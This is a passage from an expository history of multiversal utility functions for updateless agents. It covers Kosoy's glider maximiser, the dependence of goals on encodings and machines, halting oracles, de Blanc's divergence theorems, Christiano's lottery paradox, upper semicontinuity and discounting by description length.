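This integral plays the same role as the earlier sum over a universal Turing machine's programs. An integral is needed because there are too many infinite sequences to add up one by one, but one can assign a probability to the set of all sequences that share a beginning. Suppose *U* is 3 for every sequence that begins with 11, 1 for every sequence that begins with 01, and 0 for the rest. If the machine's output begins with 11 with probability 0.2 and with 01 with probability 0.1, the expected utility is 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.7.

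### Scoring a policy

The machine and the utility function fix *E(U)* completely, so it is a single number, like the constant utility in Nesov's ambient control. The agent cannot compute this number and has to estimate it. In a comment, Kosoy wrote the value of a policy *a* in effect as

$$\mathrm{val}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,E(U) \;\big|\; \text{the agent implements } a\,\big]$$

The inner *E* averages over universes. The outer one averages over the agent's logical uncertainty about the result.

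Suppose the agent thinks *E(U)* is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.44 if its code implements *a*, and is sure *E(U)* is 0.41 if its code implements *b*. It then values *a* at 0.42 and prefers *a* to *b*. As in Dai's theory, programs with no logical link to the agent's code do not affect the comparison, and the agent never updates μ on what it sees.

### Releasing the glider maximiser

A cell's next state in the Game of Life depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours, so no influence travels faster than one cell per step. The cells that an agent can affect therefore form a region that widens by one cell on every side at each step. Kosoy calls this region *V* the agent's forward light cone, by analogy with the part of space and time that a flash of light can reach. Her description of the agent's original goal corresponds to the formula

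$$U_G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, n(h,t)$$

where *h* is a history of the Game of Life and *n(h, t)* is the number of gliders inside *V* at step *t*. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later gliders count for less and keeps the total finite.

This function is undefined for a world of particles. To extend it, Kosoy first drops the rules of the game, so a history is now any assignment of live or dead to the cells of *V* at every step, even one in which cells flicker at random. She then fixes an encoding *f* that pairs each history with exactly one binary sequence and each sequence with exactly one history. Decoding a sequence that describes particles therefore also gives a history, although its cells will almost certainly break the rules everywhere.

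The extended function rewards gliders and penalises broken rules. Written out from Kosoy's description in words and her answers to comments, it is

$$U(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \big[\,n_W(h,t) - c\, b(h,t)\,\big], \qquad h = f^{-1}(x)$$

Here *n_W* counts the gliders among cells that obey the rules, *b* counts the cells in *V* that break them, and *c* is a positive constant. A cell breaks the rules at step *t* if its state differs from the one the rules give from step *t* − 1.

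With a discount factor of 1/2, the weights of the steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. A history with two gliders at every step and no broken rules has a utility of 2 × 2, or 4. A history with three gliders and one rule-breaking cell at every step has a utility of 6 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.5, the second history has a utility of 5 and the agent prefers it. If *c* is 2, its utility is 2 and the agent prefers the first. The two histories have equal utility when *c* is 1.

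The penalty lets the function tolerate small errors. Suppose a computer is running a Game of Life and a cosmic ray flips one cell at step 3. That cell breaks the rules once, but its neighbours then follow the rules from the altered state. The flip lowers the utility by *c*/8, plus the value of any gliders it destroys. Pure noise is much worse. If every cell is a coin flip, half of them will break the rules at each step. When *V* starts as a single cell, it contains (2*t* + 1)² cells at step *t*, and the discounted penalty comes to 16.5*c*. A grid with no live cells at any step obeys the rules perfectly and has a utility of 0, so the agent would rather have an empty Game of Life than none.

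### Finding a Game of Life inside a computer

A commenter asked how this function could recognise the cells of a Game of Life running on his own computer, since it is hard to define what counts as a "thing" in every possible universe. The worry seems justified, because the encoding *f* contains no information about memory chips, so applying it to a description of our universe will produce noise.

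Kosoy's answer relies on the weights rather than the utility function. Let *P* be a program that writes a description of our universe. Let *e* be a second program, an extractor, that reads this description and writes the states of the cells in the computer's Game of Life, in the order *f* requires. Together, *P* and *e* form a longer program whose output is also an infinite sequence, so it belongs to the multiverse, and *f* decodes it as a history with gliders. Kosoy expected *e* to be fairly short because computers store the cells in a natural way. The combined program therefore has a significant weight. The agent's decisions help determine what *P* writes, so they also affect how many gliders the decoded history contains.

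Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits long and *e* is 200. The combined program has a tiny weight, 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, but the agent only compares policies, and any program that uses *P* includes the same 1,000 bits. If another computer stores its grid in a more scrambled way and needs an extractor of 220 bits, its gliders count for about a millionth as much. The extractor also has to locate the computer, so gliders in places that are easy to specify count for more. And since a computer's grid is finite while *V* grows forever, the extractor must fill in the remaining cells, perhaps as dead ones, though this breaks some rules where a pattern runs into the edge.

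Dai had earlier suggested giving the parts of a universe their own measures. Kosoy pointed out that her construction does this automatically, because a part of a universe can count as a universe. She thought some penalty for places that are hard to specify was necessary, because otherwise the total would depend mostly on Boltzmann brains, momentary brains that form by chance from random matter in a vast enough universe. Dai agreed that some penalty was needed but saw no strong reason for this one.

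Dai also asked why the agent should care only about a program's output and not about the computation that produces it. A program that outputs a fragment of a universe's distant future has to compute everything that came before. If events inside the computation also counted, an easily specified fragment would make up a much smaller share of what the agent cares about. The same question applies to Kosoy's extractor, because it discards nearly all of the universe that *P* has computed.

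Another commenter doubted that the formula could handle explanations with several levels, with physics at the bottom and gliders higher up. Either *f* has to identify the gliders in the physics, in which case defining *f* is most of the work, or the Solomonoff measure has to give more weight to programs that contain the higher level explicitly. The commenter thought that short programs would probably model only the physics, and that any higher levels they did contain might not be the ones people use.

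Kosoy replied that this objection treats the sequence as data for an observer to explain, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. In her construction, a sequence has no fixed relation to any one description of the universe. Every program contributes to the average, but only those that write the agent's universe in a form compatible with *f* affect the choice of policy. She planned to address the separation between levels in a later post.

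This explains how the function can apply to a Game of Life running on a computer without containing a definition of computers. But the function also counts every other extractor, or way of decoding the universe, and gives simpler ones more weight. Kosoy compared this to the science fiction writer Greg Egan's dust theory, in which scattered events can make up a mind if some rule connects them in the right way.

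Some of these decodings have nothing to do with Games of Life. One extractor might check whether the agent raises its left hand, and write a history full of gliders if it does and an empty grid if it does not. Another might do the reverse. The two programs cancel out if they are equally long, but if the one that rewards a raised hand is three bits shorter, it has eight times the weight, and the agent has some reason to raise its hand. It isn't obvious that such programs are much longer than one that reads a memory chip. So the ontology problem has become a question about program lengths, because the agent will pursue the gliders its designers had in mind only if the extractors that find them outweigh the others. Kosoy remarks that computers encode the cells naturally, which is a reason to hope that they will but doesn't prove it.

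The commenter who raised the question of levels preferred to give the programs in Solomonoff induction access to a built-in simulator of the Game of Life. A program that models a world containing a Game of Life could then be shorter if it called the simulator, and the way the best program used the simulator would show where the game was. But a program that includes its own simulator would be only slightly longer, which is especially a problem when cosmic rays make the real game differ slightly from the built-in one. The commenter suggested making the built-in simulator faster, or having it supply information about the game that was not available elsewhere, but admitted that both ideas had serious flaws.

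### Changing the encoding

Many encodings would serve as *f*. Kosoy gave three examples. The first two simply write live and dead cells as 1 and 0 or the other way round. In the third, a cell is live if the number of 1s up to that point in the sequence is odd. The same five bits then describe different cells:

| Encoding | Cells described by 0 1 1 0 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 means live | dead, live, live, dead, live |
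| 0 means live | live, dead, dead, live, dead |
| Odd number of 1s so far means live | dead, live, dead, dead, live |

Kosoy claimed that the choice of encoding makes only a marginal difference to expected utilities, because replacing *f* with another encoding *g* changes the weights by at most a factor of about 2ᴷ. *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the translation between the two encodings. If a program writes the sequence for some history under *f*, adding a *K*-bit translator makes it write the sequence for the same history under *g*. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the history's weight under *g* is at least 2⁻ᴷ times its weight under *f*. The same argument in reverse gives the upper limit. If the translator is 20 bits long, no weight changes by more than a factor of about a million.

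A limited change in the weights can still reverse a decision. Suppose policy *a* gives a utility of 1 in histories with a total weight of 0.010, and policy *b* gives the same utility in other histories with a total weight of 0.005. The agent chooses *a*. Even if *K* is 2, another encoding could lower the first weight to 0.0025 and raise the second to 0.020, and the agent would choose *b*.

This worst case requires an encoding that treats the two kinds of history very differently. Exchanging 0s and 1s throughout favours neither kind. Kosoy made this point with her three encodings. If an agent inside a Game of Life chooses one action over another, the resulting histories correspond to completely different sequences under each encoding, but the effect on the number of gliders is very similar.

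The commenter who had asked about levels called 2ᴷ "a pretty large factor". Kosoy answered that changing the universal Turing machine has an effect of similar size, and that such differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The commenter replied that this is true of beliefs but not of utilities. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a factor of 2ᴷ is tolerable because it causes at most *K* errors. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* states the standard result that if a computable probability distribution generates the observations, the predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities, and quickly. But no observation can show an agent that it cares too much about one kind of universe.

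Evidence can remove part of the problem. The agent can choose a policy that responds to observations, and an observation that is a million times more likely in one kind of universe than in another cancels a millionfold error in their relative weights. But evidence can't help if two histories look the same to the agent for as long as it exists and differ only in some region it never sees. The agent's choice between helping one and helping the other will then always depend on the encoding.

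### A perverse encoding

The commenter also asked what would happen with an unreasonable encoding, such as one that produces gliders only if the universe has some silly property. The agent would then seem to care about the silly property rather than gliders. Kosoy replied that *f* has to pair histories and sequences one to one, so it cannot create or destroy information. Under any encoding, some programs will produce gliders and others will not.

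That reply does not fully meet the objection, because an encoding can change how much weight the gliders have without removing any. The commenter developed this into a way to control the agent, which starts with a short rule that assigns a silly action to each possible observation, such as "always move left". The agent has only partial information, so whatever it observes, infinitely many histories fit its observations and make moving left a good idea. One can then design *f* so that those histories correspond to sequences with high weight. The encoding need not be much longer than the silly rule, and the agent will follow the rule unless it has unrealistically good information about the world.

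Suppose a plain encoding gives a total weight of 0.001 to the histories in which moving left saves the gliders, and 0.009 to those in which moving right saves them. The agent moves right. An encoding that swaps the two groups' sequences also swaps their weights, so the agent moves left. It still wants gliders and reasons correctly, but it acts mainly for the sake of histories to which a plain encoding gives little weight.

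Kosoy accepted that the weights of Game of Life histories depend on *f*, but replied that they depend just as strongly on the choice of universal Turing machine. Making the agent take a silly action by changing the encoding takes about as much complexity as doing so by changing the machine.

So the encoding adds no new kind of arbitrariness, but this is reassuring only if the choice of machine is harmless. Müller had tried to find a natural machine and failed. When another commenter wished for a unique probability distribution over machines, Kosoy answered that the choice of a Solomonoff measure is as arbitrary as the choice of a utility function. The machine, the encoding, and the formula with its constants β and *c* therefore define the agent's goal together.

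Designers are unlikely to accidentally write an encoding that makes an agent always move left. A bias of 10 or 20 bits is a more realistic danger, and could come with any ordinary choice of machine and encoding. It would be hard to notice and could change the agent's tradeoffs between universes by a factor of a thousand or a million.

### Universes that no program can compute

Kosoy's domain includes sequences that no program can write, but the Solomonoff measure gives them all zero weight. One example is the sequence whose *n*th bit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. If our universe contained a halting oracle, a device that could always supply the right bit, a complete and infinite record of its answers would have zero weight in the agent's calculation.

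*is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005) illustrates the problem with a story. Aliens offer to sell black boxes that they say are halting oracles, each able to answer one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People want to buy the boxes, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its prior gives halting oracles zero probability, so it concludes that the sample must have been right by chance. Dai thought that people would eventually believe the aliens, and that this kind of prior therefore fails to capture what we mean by induction.

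The machine in the story gives up too early, because it has a better explanation than chance. Suppose the scientists ask about a million programs, which would take 114 years. A program that contains the number of those million that halt can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest will never halt. The number takes only about 20 bits to write down, whereas a million lucky guesses would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The program might take unimaginably long to run, but the Solomonoff measure doesn't depend on running time.

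A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* made the related point that an agent can use the box by acting as if any program it labels endless will never halt. A computer can follow that strategy, so Solomonoff induction would learn it if it worked. The agent could then rely on the box without believing it to be an oracle.

Dai considered basing the prior on a more powerful machine with a halting oracle. But no such machine can solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind, so the same difficulty arises with a higher-level oracle. He had also proposed measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in formal set theory, even if no program could produce the object from that description. A prior based on this measure covers much more, but it still gives zero probability to a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true.

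The 2012 list contains a more general argument, based on Berry's paradox. Given any probability distribution *P*, we can describe the first object whose probability under *P* is less than 1/*n*, where *n* is an enormous number with a short name. This description is short, so a distribution that favours everything with a short description should give the object a higher probability, but *P* by definition does not. Since this is true of every *P*, Dai concluded that perhaps nobody can fully formalise induction.

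One commenter objected that the description does not help a program compute the object, so Solomonoff induction would not count it as a description. Dai asked in reply how we could be so sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds the object and shows it to us. Another commenter preferred to assume that all relevant physics is computable, because otherwise we would not know what to do. The list leaves open whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice despite having the wrong beliefs.

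Dai raised the problem again under Kosoy's post. He thought the agent needed a measure that gives some weight to uncomputable universes, and said he did not know how to make an updateless agent care about all possible mathematical structures. Kosoy answered that the agent is computable, so it cannot evaluate uncomputable hypotheses directly. At most, it can prove things about them in a formal theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. She argued that if the agent tested an alien artefact and its answers agreed with every proof the agent could construct, the simplest hypothesis would be that the artefact gives whatever answer ZFC can prove, not that it is an oracle. An artefact that searched for proofs would sometimes search forever, but she would rather allow universes that get stuck than uncomputable ones.

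Dai changed the example so that the artefact always answers within a fixed time, never contradicts ZFC, and gives plausible answers even where ZFC proves nothing. Kosoy said she would then assume that it uses a stronger theory, perhaps one that humans could never formulate. Dai pointed out that any such theory leaves some questions unanswered, so with enough time one could rule out every simple theory. An agent that initially gave the artefact a nonzero probability of being an oracle should therefore become increasingly confident that it is one. Kosoy replied that we could never know that an unknown theory is unable to settle a particular question. When Dai asked whether the probability that the artefact uses such a theory wouldn't still approach zero as the tests went on, Kosoy withdrew that argument and offered a theorem instead.

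Call a sequence *x* testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and keep revising a score between 0 and 1, so that the score approaches 1 if the sequence is *x* and 0 if it is anything else. Kosoy stated that every testable sequence is computable. She offered to spell out the proof, and one can go as follows:

1. From some stage *N* onwards, the score of *x* stays above one half.
2. Any other sequence falls below one half at some stage after *N*, and the program discovers this after reading finitely many bits.
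3. To find the first bit of *x*, examine longer and longer strings, and discard those whose score has fallen below one half after stage *N*. After a finite time, every string that begins with the wrong bit is gone.
4. Repeat this for the second bit, the third, and so on. This procedure computes *x*.

No computable test of this kind can therefore confirm that a box is a halting oracle. But the result depends on how strict the test is. A halting oracle passes if an impostor's score only has to settle below 1, rather than at 0. At stage *n*, the test runs the first *n* programs for *n* steps each and compares the results with the box's answers. If the first *m* answers agree, the score is 1 − 1/(*m* + 1). For a true oracle, any early disagreement disappears once the program in question halts, so the score approaches 1. An impostor's first wrong answer stays wrong, so its score stops rising.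 But an impostor that makes its first mistake on question 1,000,001 would settle at about 0.999999. No amount of testing can make anyone certain that a box is a true oracle, although testing does expose an impostor for certain if a program halts after the box answered that it wouldn't.

Kosoy thought that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level, and that uncomputable ones are imaginary structures that arise when people manipulate mathematical symbols. Dai allowed that she could be right, but noted that many mathematicians seem to think they study something real. He did not want to build her assumption into an artificial intelligence that might be unable to reject it if it proved false. Kosoy saw this as one case of a wider problem. Human reasoning has no well-defined set of formal assumptions, but an artificial intelligence apparently would, so she thought some loss was inevitable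 when people handed over control. Dai still thought the standard for building in fundamental assumptions should be higher.

The omission has a limited effect on the glider maximiser. The Solomonoff measure gives positive weight to every finite string of bits, including one that records a real oracle working for a century. Because of the discount factor, the early steps of a history determine nearly all of its utility. If *f* lists the cells step by step, the agent therefore considers every possibility that could matter much to it, and the dispute is only about how much weight each should get. Dai's objection is stronger for an agent that values an infinite structure as a whole, or a structure that no binary sequence can describe. Such an agent could still care about the structure, even though Kosoy's theorem limits what it could confirm.

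## Conditions such a function must meet (2007–2022)

Kosoy's expected utility is an average over all binary sequences, which exists only if the utilities are not too large for their weights. To guarantee this, she assumed that the utility function is bounded, meaning that every universe's utility lies between two fixed numbers. The glider maximiser's function is bounded because its discount factor shrinks faster than the region of cells grows.

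If utilities are unbounded, the weighted sum can easily diverge. Suppose universe *n* has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of 4ⁿ. It contributes 2ⁿ, so the total, 2 + 4 + 8 + …, is infinite. An action that doubled every utility would also have an infinite total, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it. If the utilities alternate in sign, the running total goes −2, 2, −6, 10 and never converges.

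Slower growth can make the total finite in some cases. If universe *n* has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and a utility of 1.5ⁿ, it contributes 0.75ⁿ and the total is 3. But *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proved that no unbounded computable utility function grows slowly enough for an agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously.

### Programs that name large numbers

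De Blanc's agent faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its results so far, and some program can compute a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

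It follows that the expected utility of the new input does not converge. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. List all programs, and let *B(n)* be the largest number that any of the first *n* outputs. No computable function *f* stays ahead of *B*. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own position *n* in the list and outputs *f(n)* + 1, so *B(n)* would be larger than *f(n)* after all.
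2. Turn each of these programs into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats all the known results. For a new input, it runs the program to get a number, then searches through possible outputs until it finds one whose utility is at least that large in absolute value.
3. This conversion is mechanical, so the lower limits on the hypotheses' probabilities shrink at a computable rate.
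4. The utilities keep pace with *B*, which repeatedly overtakes every computable rate. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge.

The conversion adds a fixed number of bits to the program's length. If a 100-bit program specifies a number and the conversion adds 50 bits, the hypothesis has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰, but the number can be far larger than 2¹⁵⁰. The second step also shows why a slowly growing utility function does not help. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of the output, the search continues until it reaches a larger output.

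De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and assigns a utility to its entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If a program can find finite beginnings of such sequences that guarantee arbitrarily high utilities, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find beginnings that guarantee arbitrarily low utilities, the expected utility is always undefined. Gathering evidence does not help, because some of the environments that cause the problem fit everything the agent has seen.

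The differences in expected utility between policies do not converge either. The environments in this proof give the agent the same observations whatever it does, so they do not contribute to those differences. But it is just as easy to write an environment that delivers the enormous utility only if the agent's next action is "left", and another that requires "right", and these do contribute.

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends on perceptions, which he compared to assuming that people care about their perception of their family rather than their family itself. Dropping this assumption does not solve the problem for a multiversal utility function like Kosoy's. In her construction, a program outputs the universe itself, so the same method produces universes of enormous utility.

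De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution, but he listed two alternatives. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility function could be uncomputable. For example, he stated that if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, every policy has a finite expected utility even though utilities are unbounded. This is true if the *n*th program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, as in his sample distribution, but false if a hypothesis of complexity *K* has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. With those weights, sequences that encode *k*-bit numbers have a total weight of at least some constant times 1/*k*², and most have a complexity of about *k* or more. They therefore contribute at least a constant times 1/*k* to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

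### A life without end

A commenter on Kosoy's post doubted that a human's utility function would be bounded in a universe where that person lived forever. Kosoy answered that a bounded function can still give extra credit for endless life. For example, *T* years of life could have a utility of

$$U(T) = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}$$

and an endless life a utility of 2. If τ is 100 years, a life of 100 years scores 0.63 and one of 1,000 years scores 0.99995. An agent with this function would give up a certain 1,000 years for a gamble between endless life and immediate death if the chance of endless life were above one half. It would refuse the gamble at one in a million, however, so tiny chances of endless life do not take over its decisions.

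The drawback is that the agent hardly distinguishes 1,000 years from a million, since their utilities differ by less than 0.0001. A larger τ only delays the point at which additional finite years stop mattering much. Some people reject any such point. An older comment, which the computer scientist Paul Christiano later quoted under his own post on unbounded utilities, said that the utility function is "not up for grabs" and expressed a love of life without any upper bound.

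The commenter liked Kosoy's trick but wondered whether the problem with unbounded functions was a reason to abandon numerical utilities. A similar problem arises even without numerical utilities.

### A lottery that is better than itself

That post, Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), assumes only that an agent prefers some lotteries to others, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. Christiano shows that no such preferences have all three of these properties:

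- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers *A* to *B* and also *B* to *A*.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. A coin flip between the next outcome in the series and a fixed baseline is therefore always better than having the current one for certain.
- Dominance: if you replace every prize in a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better.

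To see the conflict, suppose the prizes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, in units of whatever the agent values without limit. The table shows a lottery over these prizes and an improvement to each prize.

| Prize | Probability | Replace it with a coin flip between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 and 27 |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery gives 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as the old lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

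One can avoid the problem by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable, but this means giving up dominance. Christiano found this unsatisfying because an agent that expects infinite value becomes indifferent to receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or to doubling the probability of every good world. Ignoring small probabilities also violates dominance, even for lotteries with finitely many prizes.

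The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has prizes of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. Pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on makes every pair negative, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. Leaving the first on its own and pairing the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on makes every part positive, so the lottery seems better than nothing. Avoiding this contradiction requires giving up a weaker principle, that a lottery made entirely of parts better than nothing is itself better than nothing.

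Christiano thought that someone committed to unbounded utilities should take the drastic step of no longer representing uncertainty with probabilities. He acknowledged that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas had already made a very similar argument. He contributes to the question here by showing that the problem does not depend on the Solomonoff measure or on any computable function. Changing the universal Turing machine or replacing the utility function with a ranking will not remove it.

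### Can probabilities shrink fast enough?

Several readers replied that unbounded utilities are harmless as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. Christiano's proof requires preferences over all lotteries, including those with infinite expected value, which an agent might never face. This reply is fair in general, but de Blanc's theorem shows that it fails for Solomonoff weights. As Christiano explained, a program can pick a huge utility at random and then loop through outcomes until it finds one that good, so the measure gives this lottery a reasonable probability.

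Another reader proposed a "leverage penalty", which assigns a very low prior probability to any one decision affecting an enormous number of people. Christiano replied that a universe with that many people could also contain that many ordinary decisions, made in the same way for the same reasons. The stakes would then be just as large without anyone being in a special position. This answer applies directly to an updateless agent, because its policy controls the decisions of all its copies.

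Other readers wanted to allow only finitely many outcomes. One suggested multiplying the greatest possible density of data by the volume of space and time that we can still affect, which gives a finite number of possible futures. That may be true under our physics, but an agent that considers every program cannot assume our physics. Christiano objected that limiting each decision to finitely many outcomes would not work if you might face infinitely many different decisions in your life. Your parents' choices affect how you make those decisions, so your parents would already have faced infinitely many outcomes.

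Anyone who builds a computable multiversal utility function on the Solomonoff measure has to accept a bound or give up expected utility. This does not prove that people's values are bounded. Christiano admitted that unboundedness is a statement about our preferences, so it is not clear that we "get to" reject it.

### The button that can always wait

An agent with a bounded utility function can still choose badly. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives the example of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent can press a button at any time step. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. At each step, waiting seems harmless because the agent can press the button later. If it reasons this way at every step, it never presses the button and gets 0.

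Kosoy blamed the utility function. One can write each history as a binary sequence with a 1 at every step where the agent presses the button. Compare the histories with a single press:

- Press at step 1: 1 0 0 0 0 …, utility 1
- Press at step 2: 0 1 0 0 0 …, utility 1
- Press at step 3: 0 0 1 0 0 …, utility 1
- Never press: 0 0 0 0 0 …, utility 0

The later the press, the longer the history agrees with the one in which the agent never presses. In this sense the histories approach "never", but their utilities stay at 1 and then drop to 0 at the limit. Kosoy's condition, upper semicontinuity, forbids such a drop. Whenever histories *x*₁, *x*₂, … approach a history *x*, it requires that

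$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} U(x_n) \le U(x)$$

This means the utilities of the approaching histories must not keep exceeding the limit's utility by any fixed amount. For the button, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the function fails the condition.

Upper semicontinuity guarantees that some history is best. There is a sequence of histories whose utilities converge to the highest level that any history can reach or approach. Each position in a history has only finitely many possible values, so infinitely many histories in the sequence share the same first bit, infinitely many of those share the same second bit, and so on. These shared bits form a history that some of the histories in the sequence approach. By upper semicontinuity, its utility is at least as high as the level to which the sequence's utilities converge, so it is a best history.

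Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with no best history. The agent receives 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*, and nothing if it never does. The possible scores are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so pressing one step later is always better. With Kosoy's button, every history with a press reaches the maximum of 1, so a best history exists, but the agent may fail to bring one about.

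Kosoy claimed that upper semicontinuity resolves the paradox in the precise sense that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had considered in 2013, but she omitted the proof as too long for the post. A short argument covers the case of a single agent with full control over its history. Suppose the agent always keeps the maximum utility within reach. Then for every *n*, some history with the maximum utility agrees with the actual one for *n* steps. These histories approach the actual one, so by upper semicontinuity the actual one has the maximum utility too. Therefore, if putting something off forever would forfeit the maximum, at some step the agent can see that one more delay will put the maximum out of reach. This argument does not cover a chain of agents in which each builds a successor and has to trust its reasoning, a setting for which Kosoy thought the paradox was important.

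### Goals the condition excludes

Under upper semicontinuity, an agent can want something never to happen, but it cannot want something to happen eventually while being indifferent to when. The condition allows a utility of 1 for never pressing the button and 0 for pressing it, because the utility jumps upwards at the limit. A designer who wants the button pressed can satisfy the condition by making utility fall with delay, for instance by giving a press at step *n* a utility of 0.99ⁿ. The utilities then approach 0, the value of never pressing, and the agent does best to press at once.

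Kosoy's reward for endless life is also permitted. Finite lives have utilities that approach 1, and the endless life they approach has a utility of 2. But a function that gives *T* points for *T* years of life cannot assign a finite value to an endless life, because upper semicontinuity would require that value to be at least *T* for every *T*. On binary sequences, upper semicontinuity therefore implies an upper bound but not a lower one, so Kosoy still has to assume boundedness separately.

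Every computable function on these sequences meets the condition, as Kosoy noted, because it is continuous. A program that calculates a utility to a given accuracy reads only finitely many bits, so histories that share those bits have almost the same utility. Wyeth and Hutter, who extend AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, require full continuity and prove that an optimal policy then exists. Their requirement is stricter than Kosoy's and would exclude her reward for endless life, because its value jumps from 1 to 2.

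They also identify a gap in any function defined only on infinite sequences: some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, and no general method can filter them out. Suppose the output begins with 1 with probability 0.4, begins with 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise never starts. Utility is 1 for sequences that begin with 1 and 0 for the others. Ignoring the programs that print nothing and rescaling the probabilities gives an expected utility of 0.5, while treating their output as unknown gives anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

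A common interpretation in this literature is that the agent's history ends there, as if it had died, so the utility function must also cover finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation. They explore instead treating the missing probability as ignorance and assuming the worst continuation, which gives 0.4 here. That choice makes the value easier to approximate from below, but they point out that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. Kosoy was willing to allow universes that get stuck, so her function also needs a rule for them.

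### The far future as another beginning

The glider maximiser discounts a glider at step t by a factor of βᵗ. People often choose exponential discounting because it keeps the trade-off between a glider now and one ten steps later the same, whenever "now" is. Kosoy thought this reason was weaker in her setting, because a binary sequence has a definite first bit, so its dates are not all alike.

A more surprising consequence is that the discount in the formula is not the one the agent ends up following. If a program writes a universe, a slightly longer program can run it, throw away everything before step *n*, and print the rest. The extra instructions take about *K(n)* bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of *n*. What was the distant future of one sequence is now the start of another, where the utility function does not discount it at all. Adding up all the possible starting points *s*, an event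 at step *n* has an effective weight of about

$$D(n) \approx \sum_{s=0}^{n} 2^{-K(s)}\, \beta^{\,n-s}$$

Suppose β is 0.99 and *n* is one million. The ordinary discount is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. But on an ordinary machine *K*(1,000,000) is a few dozen bits at most. If it is 30, the sequence that starts at step one million contributes 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. The agent therefore gives events a million steps away far more weight than the ordinary discount would.

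Changing the formula cannot make the agent much more short-sighted. Kosoy thought that 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾ falls more slowly than any computable discount with a finite total, and this follows from the same result that limits how much a small mind can care about a universe. The effective weights still have a finite total, so the far future as a whole has only finite weight.

These weights decline unevenly. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description, so step 10¹⁰⁰ may count almost as much as step one million. A typical 100-digit number takes about 330 bits to describe, so a typical step of that size has a weight of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. If the agent could choose when to make its gliders, it might save its resources for a step merely because the step's number has a short description.

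### Is an easily located moment worth more?

Dai had accepted a similar pattern in an earlier comment. He imagined a universe that ends so late that even the number of digits in its final time can't be written down, and concluded that its early moments would have a much higher measure than a random moment. Yudkowsky found this part of the idea "really suspicious" and did not see why later events should be less real just because locating them takes more information.

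Kosoy did not find it suspicious and replied by appealing to Boltzmann brains. Her reply shows that remote moments need some discount, but a plain exponential discount would also keep Boltzmann brains from dominating.

Dai questioned this penalty because, in a universe with infinite time, he was not sure he should care much more about a distant moment with a short description than about other moments from around the same time. Kosoy suggested imagining that other processes simulate each universe many times and run the easily located parts more often. That would explain the extra weight, but only if such simulations exist or the agent cares as if they did.

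Kosoy had noted that no computable function can fully cancel the extra weight of short descriptions. So if Yudkowsky's suspicion is right, a designer cannot write a utility function that removes the effect.

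## How the ontology problem returns with a physical theory (2015)

No agent can calculate the expected utility of a multiversal utility function, which is an average over all infinite binary sequences. Practical agents instead observe their surroundings, adopt a theory of physics, and choose whatever looks best under that theory. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy, again writing as Squark (2015), tried to show when an updateless agent may take this shortcut. The obvious way of doing so brings back the ontology problem, even for an agent whose utility function covers every universe.

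### Replacing the multiverse with a theory

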